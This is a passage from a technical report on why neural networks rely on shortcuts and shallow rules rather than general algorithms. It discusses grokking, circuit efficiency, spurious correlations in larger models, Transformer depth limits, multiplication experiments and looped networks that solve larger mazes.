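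The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on unseen pairs, because it had memorised the answers. Nanda and colleagues kept training it on the same pairs, and after about 10,000 passes through them, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues had reported this kind of delayed generalisation in 2022 and named it grokking.

To find out how the network added, Nanda and colleagues examined its parameters and internal signals. It places each number $a$ on a circle at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ and $k$ is a whole number. It then adds the two angles, $u = w_k a$ and $v = w_k b$, using standard identities such as

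$$\cos(u+v) = \cos u \cos v - \sin u \sin v$$

An angle that passes a full turn comes back to where it started, which handles the wrap-around at 113. Finally, the network scores each possible answer $c$ with a weighted sum of $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ over several values of $k$. Every term is largest when $c$ is the right answer.

The network mainly used five values of $k$: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With a single value, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. With $k = 14$ alone, the right answer scores 1 and an answer 8 too high scores 0.998. If all five values count equally, those scores become 5 and about 1.4. Removing any of the five from the network's output made its predictions worse, while removing everything else made them slightly better.

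*Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) notes that some networks learn a different algorithm for the same task, nicknamed "pizza", and that some run several algorithms in parallel. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that a one-layer Transformer turns multiplication modulo 113 into addition, much as a slide rule does.

The network developed the general method long before its test score improved. Nanda and colleagues tracked this by removing the five frequencies from the network's output during training and measuring the loss on the training pairs. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised answers and did not use the frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it came to depend on them, but its performance on unseen pairs barely changed. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which replicated the result, attributes this to noise from the memorised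 answers. Between 9,400 and 14,000 passes, the memorised answers faded and test performance improved suddenly. A developer who stopped training when the held-out score levelled off would have missed the general rule, and the same could happen on a smaller scale with BERT and HANS.

### Why the general method wins

A lookup table grows with every pair it stores. But the circular method needs 1,130 values (a sine and a cosine for each of 113 numbers at five frequencies), whether the training set has 1,000 pairs or 12,000. Researchers call the part of a network that carries out such a method a circuit.

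The size of a circuit matters because training usually includes a penalty on large parameters, called weight decay. If $\theta$ is the list of all the network's parameters and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answers}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Suppose the lookup table needs parameters of overall size 40 to reach a given level of confidence, and the circular method needs 30. The penalties are $800\alpha$ and $450\alpha$. Switching to the circular method therefore lowers the total loss, even though the network already gets every training pair right.

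Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, call a circuit efficient if it gives confident answers with small parameter values. To measure the efficiency of memorising, they trained networks on random answers, so there was no rule to find. The more examples these networks had to learn, the larger their parameter values had to be for the same confidence. Networks that used the general circuit needed parameter values of the same size regardless of the number of training examples.

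The general circuit eventually replaces the lookup table because it is more efficient, but generalisation is delayed because training builds the general circuit more slowly. In a simplified simulation, Varma and colleagues found no delay when the two developed at the same speed, and no generalisation when the general circuit was less efficient.

With very few pairs, a table should be more efficient than the general method. Varma and colleagues therefore predicted that a network could switch from the general method back to a table. They trained networks on all the pairs until they generalised perfectly, then continued training on a small subset. When the subset was below a critical size, accuracy on the other pairs fell to almost zero. They also did 200 training runs with 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, slightly above their estimate of the critical size. At least six runs ended with partial generalisation,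 including one with 83% test accuracy.

So longer training doesn't always lead to a more general rule. Under weight decay, it moves the network towards whichever solution fits the training data with the smallest weights, and on a small training set that was the lookup table. This explanation is incomplete. Varma and colleagues don't know why the general circuit develops more slowly, and other researchers have observed grokking without weight decay, although Nanda and colleagues' networks needed some form of regularisation to grok.

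Grokking is also weaker evidence about shortcuts than it may seem, because it replaces a lookup table with a rule, and the grass shortcut is already a rule. Applying that rule to more photographs doesn't require larger weights, but memorising its exceptions does. In 1,000 of the cow photographs, a network that must get every training label right has to memorise about 50 exceptions to the grass rule or 100 exceptions to the shape rule. With 100,000 photographs, the figures are 5,000 and 10,000. If the two rules otherwise need equally large weights, weight decay favours the grass rule in both datasets. It would favour the shape rule in the long run only if that rule left fewer exceptions.

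### Combining facts after prolonged training

The unseen sums in these experiments are in-distribution because Nanda and colleagues chose the training pairs at random from the same table. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested whether prolonged training also helps out of distribution. They trained eight-layer Transformers from scratch on two tasks that used invented facts.

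In the composition task, the network has to chain two facts. For example, from "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", it should work out when Barack's wife was born. The training data contained every individual fact and many of the conclusions that follow from pairs of them. But 5% of the facts appeared only on their own, and conclusions from these facts formed the out-of-distribution test.

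The network learned its training data in about 14,000 steps, but at that point it was right on at most 9.2% of unseen in-distribution conclusions. After about 50 times as many steps, it was right on nearly all of them. Its accuracy on out-of-distribution conclusions was still zero after 2 million steps.

The other task was comparison, such as deciding which of two people is younger when the training data gives their ages separately. Wang and colleagues kept 10% of the facts from appearing in any training comparison. Here, prolonged training did produce good accuracy on comparisons that used those facts.

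They attribute the difference to where the network looks up each fact. In the composition task, the lower layers find Barack's wife and the upper layers find her year of birth. The upper layers can't access facts stored in the lower layers, so any fact that serves as the second link needs another copy higher up. Training never uses the isolated facts as second links, so it never creates upper-layer copies of them. In the comparison task, the lower layers look up both ages at the same time, so one copy of each fact is enough.

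This composition circuit works across the training distribution but not on every fact the network knows. Training longer would not have changed that, because no training example rewarded the missing copies. But out-of-distribution composition improved when Wang and colleagues changed the architecture so that layers shared parameters.

The long training may not be necessary either. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) found that Transformers with shared parameters, given enough training examples of both single and combined facts, transferred to new facts as well without grokking as with it. It also found that some grokked networks don't reason through a general circuit, and that some networks develop one without grokking.

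### Larger networks

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found, in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, that enlarging networks while keeping the same training data made them rely more on shortcuts. This is evidence against the idea that networks rely on shortcuts because they are too small. The experiments used the Waterbirds pictures and CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. The CelebA task is to tell whether someone has blond hair, and gender is a misleading cue because few of the blond people are men.

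One experiment gave extra weight to examples in small groups, so that each group counted equally in training. Networks of every size had poor worst-group accuracy (accuracy on the group they handled worst) without this weighting. When it was used, the best results came from models too small to fit all their training examples.

| Data | Best small model, worst-group accuracy | Large models that fit every training example |
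|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 74.4% | below 40% |
| Waterbirds | 73.4% | 57.6% at best |
| Simulated data | 71.5% | about 45% |

Average accuracy improved with size in all three cases, so a developer watching only the average would have chosen a larger model.

The simulated data shows how this can happen. The misleading feature is almost free of noise and matches the label in 90% of the 3,000 examples. The intended feature is so noisy that the best rule using it alone is right about 84% of the time in every group. When all groups count equally, a rule based on the misleading feature has an error rate of 50%, because it gets every example wrong in half of the groups. The rule based on the intended feature has an error rate of 16%, so a model that can't memorise does better with the intended feature.

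A large model can bring the training error to zero by learning either the shortcut or the intended rule and memorising the exceptions, of which there are about 300 for the shortcut and about 480 for the intended rule. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that large models tend towards the solution that requires less memorising, which here is the shortcut. When they made the groups equal in size, or replaced the misleading feature with noise, the largest models had the highest worst-group accuracy.

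The CelebA test is the only one of these that varied the size of a neural network trained on images. For Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues kept the features of a trained ResNet-18 fixed and varied how many random combinations of those features a simple classifier could use. Both experiments are small by current standards. Stronger penalties on the weights improved the large models' worst-group accuracy.

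In Tu and colleagues' experiments, the larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa both beat the smaller ones on HANS after fine-tuning on the same data. Shaib and colleagues found that larger OLMo-2 models handled ordinary rewording better, but not sentence patterns borrowed from another subject. Wang and colleagues found that larger Transformers learned in fewer steps but generalised in the same way as smaller ones.

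The effect of size may depend on the data, which would help reconcile these results. MultiNLI contains some counterexamples to the word-overlap shortcut, and the larger language models may have been better at learning from them. In Shaib and colleagues' training data, the link between sentence pattern and subject had no exceptions, so training did no more to discourage a larger model from using it than a smaller one. Sagawa and colleagues' data had exceptions, but the large models could memorise them.

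### Shortcuts in prompts

Language models can also pick up a shortcut from a few examples in a prompt, without further training. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) showed models four labelled examples, then asked them to label short texts, for instance as positive or negative. They added an irrelevant word or sentence to the examples with one label, then added it to test texts that should get a different label. A model that had associated the addition with the first label would give the wrong answer.

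They conclude that larger models rely more on such shortcuts. The table shows their results for OPT, a family of models from Meta, averaged over four sets of texts.

| Size of OPT model (parameters) | Ordinary accuracy | Points lost to an added word | Points lost to an added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 84.1% | 8.8 | 29.6 |
| 2.7 billion | 82.7% | 5.4 | 30.9 |
| 6.7 billion | 86.8% | 9.4 | 29.5 |
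| 13 billion | 90.0% | 18.9 | 32.9 |

Nearly all of the trend comes from the largest model, which also had the most accuracy to lose because it scored highest without the added sentence. With the sentence, it was still right about 57% of the time, compared with about 55% for the smallest model. Tang and colleagues also tested two sizes of GPT-2, and the larger one lost much more accuracy on average. But the smaller one was close to guessing on most of the tests even without the shortcut, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

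Both the meaning of the text and the added word fit the examples in the prompt, just as shape and location both fit the pictures of stars and moons. The examples therefore don't determine which cue to follow, and a model that is better at finding patterns in a prompt may find the unwanted one more often. In one test, putting the shortcut in only one of eight examples still reduced accuracy. This is a failure to recognise which pattern the user meant, and it could get worse as models grow, even if larger models had learned better rules during training.

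### More data or more varied data?

Larger datasets are usually more varied too, so a gain from adding data could come from either the size or the variety. To separate the two, Sagawa and colleagues removed examples from the large groups until all the groups were the same size. The removed examples had mostly supported the shortcut, and less than 5% of the original data was left. A large model trained on this balanced set did about as well as a small model trained on all the data, both on average and on the worst group.

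Other experiments kept the amount of data fixed and changed its content. Tu and colleagues' language models lost most of their advantage on HANS when likely counterexamples to the shortcut were deleted from the training data, while deleting the same number of random pairs did no harm. Zech and colleagues' pneumonia classifier scored misleadingly well only when the two hospitals had different pneumonia rates.

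Wang and colleagues varied quantity and composition separately in the task about chains of facts. Let $A$ be the number of single facts available for chains in training, and $\phi$ the number of training conclusions per single fact. A network that memorises everything has to store $A + \phi A$ items. The general circuit stores at most two copies of each single fact, or $2A$ items. The ratio between them is at least

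$$\frac{A + \phi A}{2A} = \frac{1+\phi}{2}$$

Memorising takes at least 4.1 times as much storage as the general circuit when there are 7.2 conclusions per fact, and at least 9.5 times as much when there are 18. These minimum ratios don't depend on the total number of facts.

The experiments fit this calculation. When Wang and colleagues added people and places but kept $\phi$ fixed, the delay before generalisation stayed at about the same number of passes through the data. When they raised $\phi$ to 18, the network was right on 96.7% of unseen in-distribution conclusions before it had finished learning its training data. Neither change helped with the facts that never appeared in chains.

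They present this as a correction to the idea of a critical dataset size, which is central to Varma and colleagues' account, but the two accounts are compatible. In addition modulo 113, the set of numbers never changes, so adding training pairs also means more examples per number. Changing only the number of pairs therefore can't separate the effect of dataset size from the effect of examples per number.

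Branwen gives an example from the video game CoinRun. Systems trained on hundreds of levels learned to solve those levels one by one and got worse at others, while systems trained on thousands began to succeed on levels they had never seen. The number of levels measures variety rather than length of training, because a system can replay the same few levels indefinitely. But a thousand levels that share a misleading regularity would not help with a level that lacks it. The training data has to include cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, which may also be why data from the whole web helped CLIP.

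### Can passive data separate cause from correlation?

An objection to the scaling hypothesis is that some training data may never reveal the right rule, however much of it there is. For most of its training, a language model predicts text that people have already written, without taking actions and observing the results. Such text can show that two things occur together without showing whether one causes the other.

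Suppose people who wear shorts buy ice cream on 90% of sunny days and 25% of other days, and the data doesn't record the weather. In a place where 80% of the days when people wear shorts are sunny, people in shorts buy ice cream $0.8 \times 90\% + 0.2 \times 25\% = 77\%$ of the time. In a place where only 20% of those days are sunny, they buy it 38% of the time. A model trained on data from both places learns an average that is wrong in each. Adding more places changes the average without making it right everywhere. The mistake matters more when the model has to choose an action, because giving people shorts won't make them buy ice cream.

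One reply is that a network could infer things the data doesn't record directly, such as the weather from mentions of sunscreen. Critics answer that passive data may fit several hidden explanations equally well, in which case the network couldn't identify the right one. Mendel inferred hidden factors of inheritance, but he did so through experiments, by crossing pea plants.

Another reply is that text on the internet includes the results of experiments. People learn most of their science from books, and a model could likewise learn from text that smoking causes cancer or that correlation isn't causation. It could still use the correlation between shorts and ice cream to predict sales, while using its causal knowledge to decide what to do. Sceptics accept that a model could learn to write correctly about causes, but doubt that it would apply this knowledge reliably in unfamiliar situations.

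Some defenders of scaling also argue that false causal beliefs are inefficient. A model that treats shorts as a cause of ice cream sales needs a separate correction for every climate, while one that represents the sun needs none. As the data grow more varied, the corrections should take up more of the model's capacity than the true explanation would. Like the argument about lookup tables, this one requires the training data to contain enough cases in which the false explanation fails.

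Both sides agree that further training in which the model acts and gets feedback could help, but they disagree about how much. A model that hands out shorts and sees no extra sales has evidence that passive records lack. Sceptics worry that such training may only replace the old correlations with ones that hold in the new setting. Kirichenko and colleagues' result on retraining the last layer partly supports the optimists, because a network can already contain the features it needs, and a little new data can be enough to make it use them. But their new data had to include pictures in which the background no longer predicted the bird.

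## Can a fixed number of steps compute the general rule?

A network may also use a shallow rule because it can't carry out the general one in the steps it has. A 12-layer Transformer passes every question through all 12 layers, whether the question is 7 × 8 or the product of two 50-digit numbers. Each layer does a lot of work in parallel, but the layers run one after another, so the number of sequential steps in a single pass is fixed. If a task needs more steps than that, the network can only approximate the answer in one pass, however long it trains. It can take more steps by writing out its reasoning or repeating its layers.

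A network's fixed number of steps explains a failure only if computing the general rule takes more steps than the network has, and the network fails because of that shortage. The second condition is harder to establish, because networks also fail on tasks they have enough steps to solve.

### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, worked out an upper limit on the problems that a Transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve. They compared Transformers with circuits made of threshold gates. A threshold gate receives 0s and 1s and checks whether at least $k$, or at most $k$, of them are 1s. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates in the longest chain from input to output, so it measures how many steps must happen in sequence.

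Shallow circuits of this kind can compute some rules that seem to need many steps. One example is parity, which is whether a string has an odd number of 1s. For a string of 100 bits, the circuit has two gates for each odd number $k$ from 1 to 99. One fires if there are at least $k$ ones, and the other fires if there are at most $k$. Both fire if there are exactly $k$ ones, and otherwise only one does. So 50 gates fire if the total is even and 51 if it is odd, and a final gate checks whether at least 51 have fired. The circuit is correct for every 100-bit string and takes two steps, while going through the string bit by bit takes 100.

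A problem belongs to the class TC⁰ if circuits of some fixed depth can solve it at every input length, using a number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of the length. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that any problem a Transformer can solve in a single pass is in this class. They also proved this for a stricter version of the class, in which one simple procedure must generate the circuit for every length.

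Most complexity theorists believe that some problems with fast ordinary algorithms lie outside TC⁰, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no Transformer can, in one pass, solve every system of linear equations or decide for every grammar and sentence whether the grammar allows the sentence.

The proof assumes that the numbers inside the network have limited precision, with a bit count that grows only as the logarithm of the input length. Earlier proofs that Transformers can compute anything assumed unlimited precision. Real networks use a fixed 16 or 32 bits per number, so limited precision is the more realistic assumption.

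The result applies as inputs get longer, and it doesn't give the length at which a Transformer fails. A network could still solve all the short cases of a problem outside the class. So the theorem doesn't explain why BERT failed on HANS, where the sentences were short and the same network could learn to handle them.

Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that the limit comes from processing all parts of an input in parallel, the same property that makes Transformers practical to train at large scale. If so, any equally parallel design would have a similar limit. They also mention that the limit could be useful because it restricts the rules a network can learn, but they have no evidence for this.

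### A hundred steps in seven rounds

The parity circuit is one example of a long sequential method with a much shorter parallel replacement. Liu and colleagues showed that such replacements are common. They studied tasks in which a system is always in one of a limited number of states, and each new symbol $\sigma_t$ changes the state $q$ by a fixed rule:

$$q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, \sigma_t)$$

For parity, the state is "odd" or "even". For someone walking along a corridor with a wall at each end, the state is their position and the symbols are "left" and "right". Applying the rule to one symbol at a time takes $T$ steps for $T$ symbols.

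A faster method is to combine the symbols before applying them to a state. Each symbol is an instruction that turns any starting state into a new one, and two neighbouring instructions can be merged into one with the same effect. If a network merges all neighbouring pairs at once in each round, 100 instructions become 50, then 25, 13, 7, 4, 2 and 1, which takes seven rounds. Doubling the length adds only one more round. Liu and colleagues proved that a Transformer can do this for any task of this type, with a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of $T$.

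Many of the tasks need even fewer layers. If a task breaks down into counters and resettable memory cells, a fixed number of layers is enough at any length, and two are enough for the corridor. If a standard conjecture is right, no fixed number is enough for some other tasks, such as tracking the order of five objects while someone shuffles them.

They then trained Transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 tasks, using strings of 100 symbols. The training data contained at most a million strings, a tiny fraction of those possible, so the networks couldn't succeed by memorising them. On every task, including the shuffling of five objects, the best network was more than 99% accurate on new strings from the same source. The harder tasks needed more layers, as the theory predicts. These figures come from the best of 20 runs, and many runs were unstable, with accuracy sometimes falling as training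 continued.

At this length, the fixed number of layers did not prevent the networks from learning the tasks. Even a string of 100,000 symbols would take only 17 rounds of merging, although a Transformer may need more than one layer per round.

### The table of odd totals

These shallow routines can be exactly right, so something other than shallowness must explain why the trained networks fail out of distribution. For parity, the weak point is the step that decides whether a total is odd. Liu and colleagues' construction stores the answers in a table, unless the network's units can compute a repeating function such as a sine wave. A table for 100-bit strings has 101 entries, one for each total from 0 to 100.

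A network can do well on random 100-bit strings without learning the whole table. If each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the number of 1s is between 35 and 65 about 99.8% of the time. A network that has learned only those 31 entries, and guesses the rest, is right on 99.9% of strings. It has to guess when a string has exactly 80 ones, but only about one random string in 2.4 billion does. If the test strings contain 70% ones on average, only about 16% of them fall in the learned range, and accuracy drops to about 58%.

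This fits the drop in accuracy that Liu and colleagues saw when the proportion of ones changed. Their Transformers also did worse on strings longer than those in training. LSTMs, an older type of network that reads one symbol at a time and updates a memory, kept perfect accuracy in both tests.

The bit-by-bit method has only four cases to learn (two states and two possible symbols) instead of a table of totals, and a single random string usually contains all four many times. So the Transformer's shortage of steps didn't make parity impossible, but it did favour a method that needs much more varied training data. The results support a weaker form of the hypothesis, in which a network with few steps per answer may have to use intermediate quantities, such as the total number of 1s, that the training data cover only in part.

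In-distribution scores hide the gaps because they are averages. György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Statistical Learning*, contrast the usual aim of training with a stricter one, which they call exact learning. If $\ell(x,\theta)$ is the loss on input $x$ of a network with parameters $\theta$, the two aims are to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\ell(x,\theta)\big] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sup_x \, \ell(x,\theta)$$

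One measure is the average loss over the data source, and the other is the loss on the worst possible input. The incomplete parity table does almost perfectly on the first and fails on the second. György and colleagues prove that such gaps arise even for very simple rules about strings of bits, unless the learner suits the task or has an enormous number of examples. They argue that developers should aim for exact learning in reasoning tasks. That aim makes sense for arithmetic, where the rules fix the right answer to every question, but less sense for recognising cows, where no rule defines the right answer for every possible photograph.

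### From short inputs to long ones

If the number of steps is what matters, networks that take one step per symbol should cope better with long inputs than Transformers. In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022), Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues tested this by training 20,910 networks on 15 tasks. Training inputs had up to 40 symbols, and test inputs had 41 to 500.

They sorted the tasks by the kind of memory a simple machine would need to solve them, following a classification the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced in 1956. Some tasks, like parity, need only a fixed amount of memory. Others, like reversing a string, need a stack, a memory in which the machine can reach only the most recently stored item. The rest need a tape that the machine can read and write anywhere.

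The team compared Transformers with four recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time: a basic recurrent network (RNN), an LSTM, an RNN with an added stack, and an RNN with an added tape. The table gives the best score from ten random starts and various settings, measured as the percentage of output symbols that were right. Guessing scores 50% on the first four tasks and 20% on bucket sort, the task of putting symbols in order.

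| Task | RNN | LSTM | RNN with stack | RNN with tape | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 52.0% |
| Reversing a string | 62.0% | 60.9% | 100% | 100% | 62.3% |
| Binary addition | 50.3% | 55.5% | 52.7% | 100% | 54.3% |
| Binary multiplication | 50.0% | 53.1% | 52.7% | 58.5% | 52.2% |
| Bucket sort | 27.9% | 99.3% | 78.1% | 70.7% | 91.9% |
| Tasks with a score of at least 90%, out of 15 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 11 | 2 |

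The basic RNN seems to have learned the general rule for parity. Its internal states fell into four clusters, one for each combination of the result so far and the last symbol read. The Transformer did barely better than guessing, although Liu and colleagues had proved that a single layer is enough to compute parity.

Delétang and colleagues suspect the problem lies in how Transformers represent position. A Transformer reads all the symbols at once, so it needs a code for each symbol's place in the string, and longer strings involve codes or distances that were absent from its training. In Transformers trained to reverse strings, the first layer's signals looked similar for lengths 40 and 50 but completely different for length 150. The team tried four kinds of position code, and no code at all, without solving the problem. If position is the cause, adding layers wouldn't help either.

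Having more steps wasn't enough either. The basic RNN takes 500 steps to read 500 symbols, yet it couldn't reverse a string because it had nowhere to store one. Adding a stack solved this. The failure on binary multiplication looks more like a shortage of steps. The number of operations in the ordinary method grows with the square of the length, but these networks take only one step per symbol, and even the RNN with a tape scored 58.5%.

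These results show what training found, and Delétang and colleagues acknowledge that better parameter settings may exist for the tasks that a network failed.

### Multiplying with familiar fragments

Large pretrained models had similar trouble with decimal multiplication. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) report in *Faith and Fate* that ChatGPT and GPT-4 got 55% and 59% of products of two three-digit numbers right. To test whether lack of practice was the cause, they fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication questions, covering most pairs of numbers up to a certain size. The model was almost perfect on held-out questions of the same sizes, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones. Training far past the point where its in-distribution accuracy levelled off, at a cost of $50,000, didn't help with the larger numbers.

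Dziri and colleagues describe each problem as a graph of small operations. To work out 7 × 49, for example, one multiplies 7 by 9 to get 63, writes down 3 and carries 6, multiplies 7 by 4 to get 28, and adds the 6 to get 34, so the answer is 343. They argue that models solve such problems by matching parts of the graph with computations seen in training, without learning a general method for combining the operations.

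Some parts of an answer are also easy to predict without the full calculation. To find them, the team measured how much knowing part of the question, $X$, reduces uncertainty about one digit of the answer, $Y$:

$$\frac{H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)}{H(Y)}$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The result is 1 if $X$ determines the digit and 0 if it gives no information about it. The last digits of two numbers always determine the last digit of their product. The first digits are nearly as useful for predicting the product's first digit. A three-digit number starting with 7 times one starting with 4 is between 280,000 and 398,701, so the product must start with 2 or 3. GPT-3 learned these patterns, and often got the first and last digits of an answer right when other digits were wrong.

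An alternative to the fragment-matching account is that a model knows the general method but makes occasional mistakes, which add up over longer calculations. Dziri and colleagues themselves prove that errors can accumulate quickly in tasks with many steps. But a rough calculation suggests that this can't be the whole explanation. Multiplying two three-digit numbers takes nine products of single digits, and multiplying two five-digit numbers takes 25. If a model gets 99% of the three-digit problems right and its errors come from the single-digit products, it should still get about 97% of the five-digit problems right, but the accuracy they observed was much lower.

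However, the result doesn't establish that the model failed because it had too few steps. The fine-tuned model still failed on larger problems after training on examples with every step written out, which gave it many more steps per answer.

### A bag of heuristics

Researchers can also look inside a model to see how it does arithmetic. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four openly available language models, including Llama3-8B, on short questions such as "226 − 68 =". They replaced the signals in one part of a model with signals recorded while the model processed a different question, and measured how much the answer changed. If it changed a lot, that part was probably involved in the calculation.

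In Llama3-8B, a small set of parts accounted for 96% of the model's behaviour on these questions. The answer formed in the second half of the network, where about 200 units per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to produce it.

Most of these units responded to simple numerical patterns. One became active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raised the score of every answer in that range. Suppose a second unit raises the score of answers that end in 8, and a third raises the score of answers between 155 and 165. For 226 − 68, the correct answer, 158, is the only one whose score all three units raise, although no single unit identifies it. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important units to patterns of this sort and called the method a "bag of heuristics".

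They conclude that the models combine many simple rules rather than using a robust algorithm or memorised answers. This method is shallow in this report's sense because the rules' effects are added together and their order doesn't matter. It was the main method from early in training, and later training refined it without replacing it. In Nanda and colleagues' small Transformer, by contrast, a general method replaced a lookup table.

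But the difference between a bag of heuristics and an algorithm can be small. Nanda and colleagues' network also added up several clues, none reliable alone, and was right on nearly every pair of numbers. A collection of clues is a general rule if it singles out the right answer for every input. Nikankin and colleagues located the mechanism using only questions the models had answered correctly, with numbers small enough to be represented as single symbols. Their experiments explain how the models get these answers, but don't show that the models work this way because they have too few layers.

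### Rules that training doesn't find

A network can fail because no setting of its parameters computes the general rule, or because training doesn't reach a setting that does. György and colleagues cite experiments in which Transformers could represent the solution to simple reasoning problems. After training, the Transformers were perfect on new examples from the same source as the training data but no better than chance on examples from a different source.

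The most direct way to show that a network can run an algorithm is to write the algorithm into its parameters by hand. *Mind The Gap* (Saldyt and Kambhampati, 2025) did this for two algorithms, using graph networks, which pass information between connected points such as junctions on a road map. The first, breadth-first search, explores outwards from a starting point in all directions at once. The second, Bellman-Ford, finds shortest routes by repeatedly updating the distance to each point. A network with only 500 parameters could run either algorithm exactly.

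They also trained ordinary, much larger networks on these two algorithms and on depth-first search, which follows one path to its end before going back to try another. On graphs of the sizes used in training, the networks were about 99% accurate on all three. The table shows their accuracy on larger graphs. For the first two columns, training included a record of the algorithm's intermediate steps.

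| Algorithm | Average | Best run | Average without the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 94.8% | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Bellman-Ford | 86.6% | 92.2% | 90.1% |
| Depth-first search | 11.8% | 21.0% | 16.5% |

For the first two algorithms, the remaining errors are failures of training, since hand-written networks solve both exactly. When Saldyt and Kambhampati continued to train those networks, average accuracy fell to about 81% for one algorithm and 82% for the other, with large differences between runs.

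Depth-first search did far worse. The researchers think this is because it is hard to run in parallel, and they propose that training is best at finding algorithms that a parallel machine can finish in few steps. To rule out other explanations, they lengthened the record of steps for breadth-first search by having it explore one neighbour at a time, and accuracy was still 92.9%. Accuracy on depth-first search was only 11.7% even with a simplified record.

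This fits the idea that training favours shallow routines, even in a network that can repeat its update many times. But Saldyt and Kambhampati did not write depth-first search into a network's parameters, so they haven't shown that this design can run it exactly. Depth-first search also requires storing the way back, so memory is another possible cause, as it was for the basic RNN on string reversal.

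### Two layers can multiply

Multiplication allows a cleaner comparison because the same network can fail or succeed at it depending on how it is trained. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained small Transformers from scratch to multiply two four-digit numbers.

Number the digits from the right, starting at 0, so that $a_i$ and $b_j$ are digits of the two numbers. The running total at position $k$ is

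$$\hat{c}_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + \left\lfloor \frac{\hat{c}_{k-1}}{10} \right\rfloor$$

The last term is the carry from the position to the right, and there is none at position 0. The answer's digit at position $k$ is the remainder after dividing $\hat{c}_k$ by 10. For 12 × 34, the totals from right to left are 8, 4 + 6 = 10, and 3 + 1 = 4, where the 1 is a carry, so the answer is 408. With four-digit numbers, the rightmost digit of the answer depends on one product of digits, and the fourth from the right depends on ten.

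The researchers trained one network to multiply using only questions and answers. They trained a second on examples that also included the written calculation, but deleted a little more of it after each pass through the data. By the end, only the questions and answers remained, and the network had to multiply without writing anything down. They trained a third network without the written steps, but also trained it to predict the running totals from its internal signals.

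| Network | Training | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | Questions and answers only | about 1% |
| 12 layers | Questions and answers only | about 1% |
| 2 layers | Written steps, gradually removed | 100% |
| 2 layers | Extra task of predicting the running totals | 99% |

Two layers are therefore enough for this task, and the network that failed had as many steps per answer as the ones that succeeded. Adding ten layers didn't help, and neither did training for 60 passes through the data instead of 13. The network failed because it got no training signal about the intermediate results.

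In the successful network, which was trained with steps that were gradually removed, the first layer picks out pairs of digits and stores information about their products at earlier positions in the text. The second layer collects the products needed for the next digit of the answer. The network trained only on questions and answers first learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost one, then the third from the right. It never learned the four in between. Bai and colleagues conclude that its training had settled at a point where small changes to the parameters no longer led towards the general method. The digits this network learned first are at the ends of the answer, where Dziri and colleagues had found that simple patterns work best.

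Larger models may still do better. Bai and colleagues mention an earlier model with 2 billion parameters that reached 95% accuracy after fine-tuning, far higher than their own 12-layer network but still below the 100% that an exact rule would give. Their experiment also covers only four-digit numbers, so it doesn't show how many layers a Transformer would need for much longer ones.

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes Bai and colleagues' explanation that the difficulty lies in connecting distant digits. It argues that the distance comes from writing the numbers in a single line. If the products of digits are laid out in a two-dimensional grid, each step of long multiplication needs only nearby information, and a network with 321 parameters that repeats one local operation is enough. That network differs from Bai and colleagues'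 in both layout and the ability to repeat a step, so its success doesn't show which of the two matters more.

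## Do more steps per answer help on unfamiliar problems?

If a network uses a shallow routine because it has too few steps, giving it more steps should help. Developers can add steps by repeating some of the network's layers or having it write out intermediate results before it answers. Both methods have worked on problems far larger than those in training, but only when other conditions were also met.

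### Repeating layers to solve larger mazes

A large maze takes more steps to solve than a small one. You can solve a maze without loops by blocking the last square of every dead end and repeating this until no dead ends are left. The squares still open form the route. Each round applies the same rule and uses only neighbouring squares, but a long dead end takes many rounds to fill.

Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, built networks that could work in a similar way. Most of the computation happened in a block of four layers that ran several times with the same parameters, so the researchers could run it more times after training. An ordinary network has no such block to repeat because every layer has different parameters.

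The networks were trained on 50,000 mazes of 9 by 9 squares and tested on mazes of 13 by 13. An answer counted as correct only if it marked the whole route exactly. Networks trained with 20 repetitions solved about half of the larger mazes when run for 20 repetitions, and more than 70% when run for 25. Reusing the layers also helped when the number of steps was the same. With 44 layers in total, networks that reused layers solved 29.7% of the larger mazes, compared with 22.5% for ordinary networks.

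In a second task, a version of parity, the network reports whether the number of 1s so far is odd at each position in a string of bits. Networks trained on 32-bit strings got more than 90% of longer strings right when they ran for extra repetitions. In one example, the answers settled from left to right, much as they would in the bit-by-bit method. Ordinary networks with 68 layers did far worse, although each of their outputs could depend on as many input bits as an output of a repeating network of the same depth.

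### When extra repetitions spoil the answer

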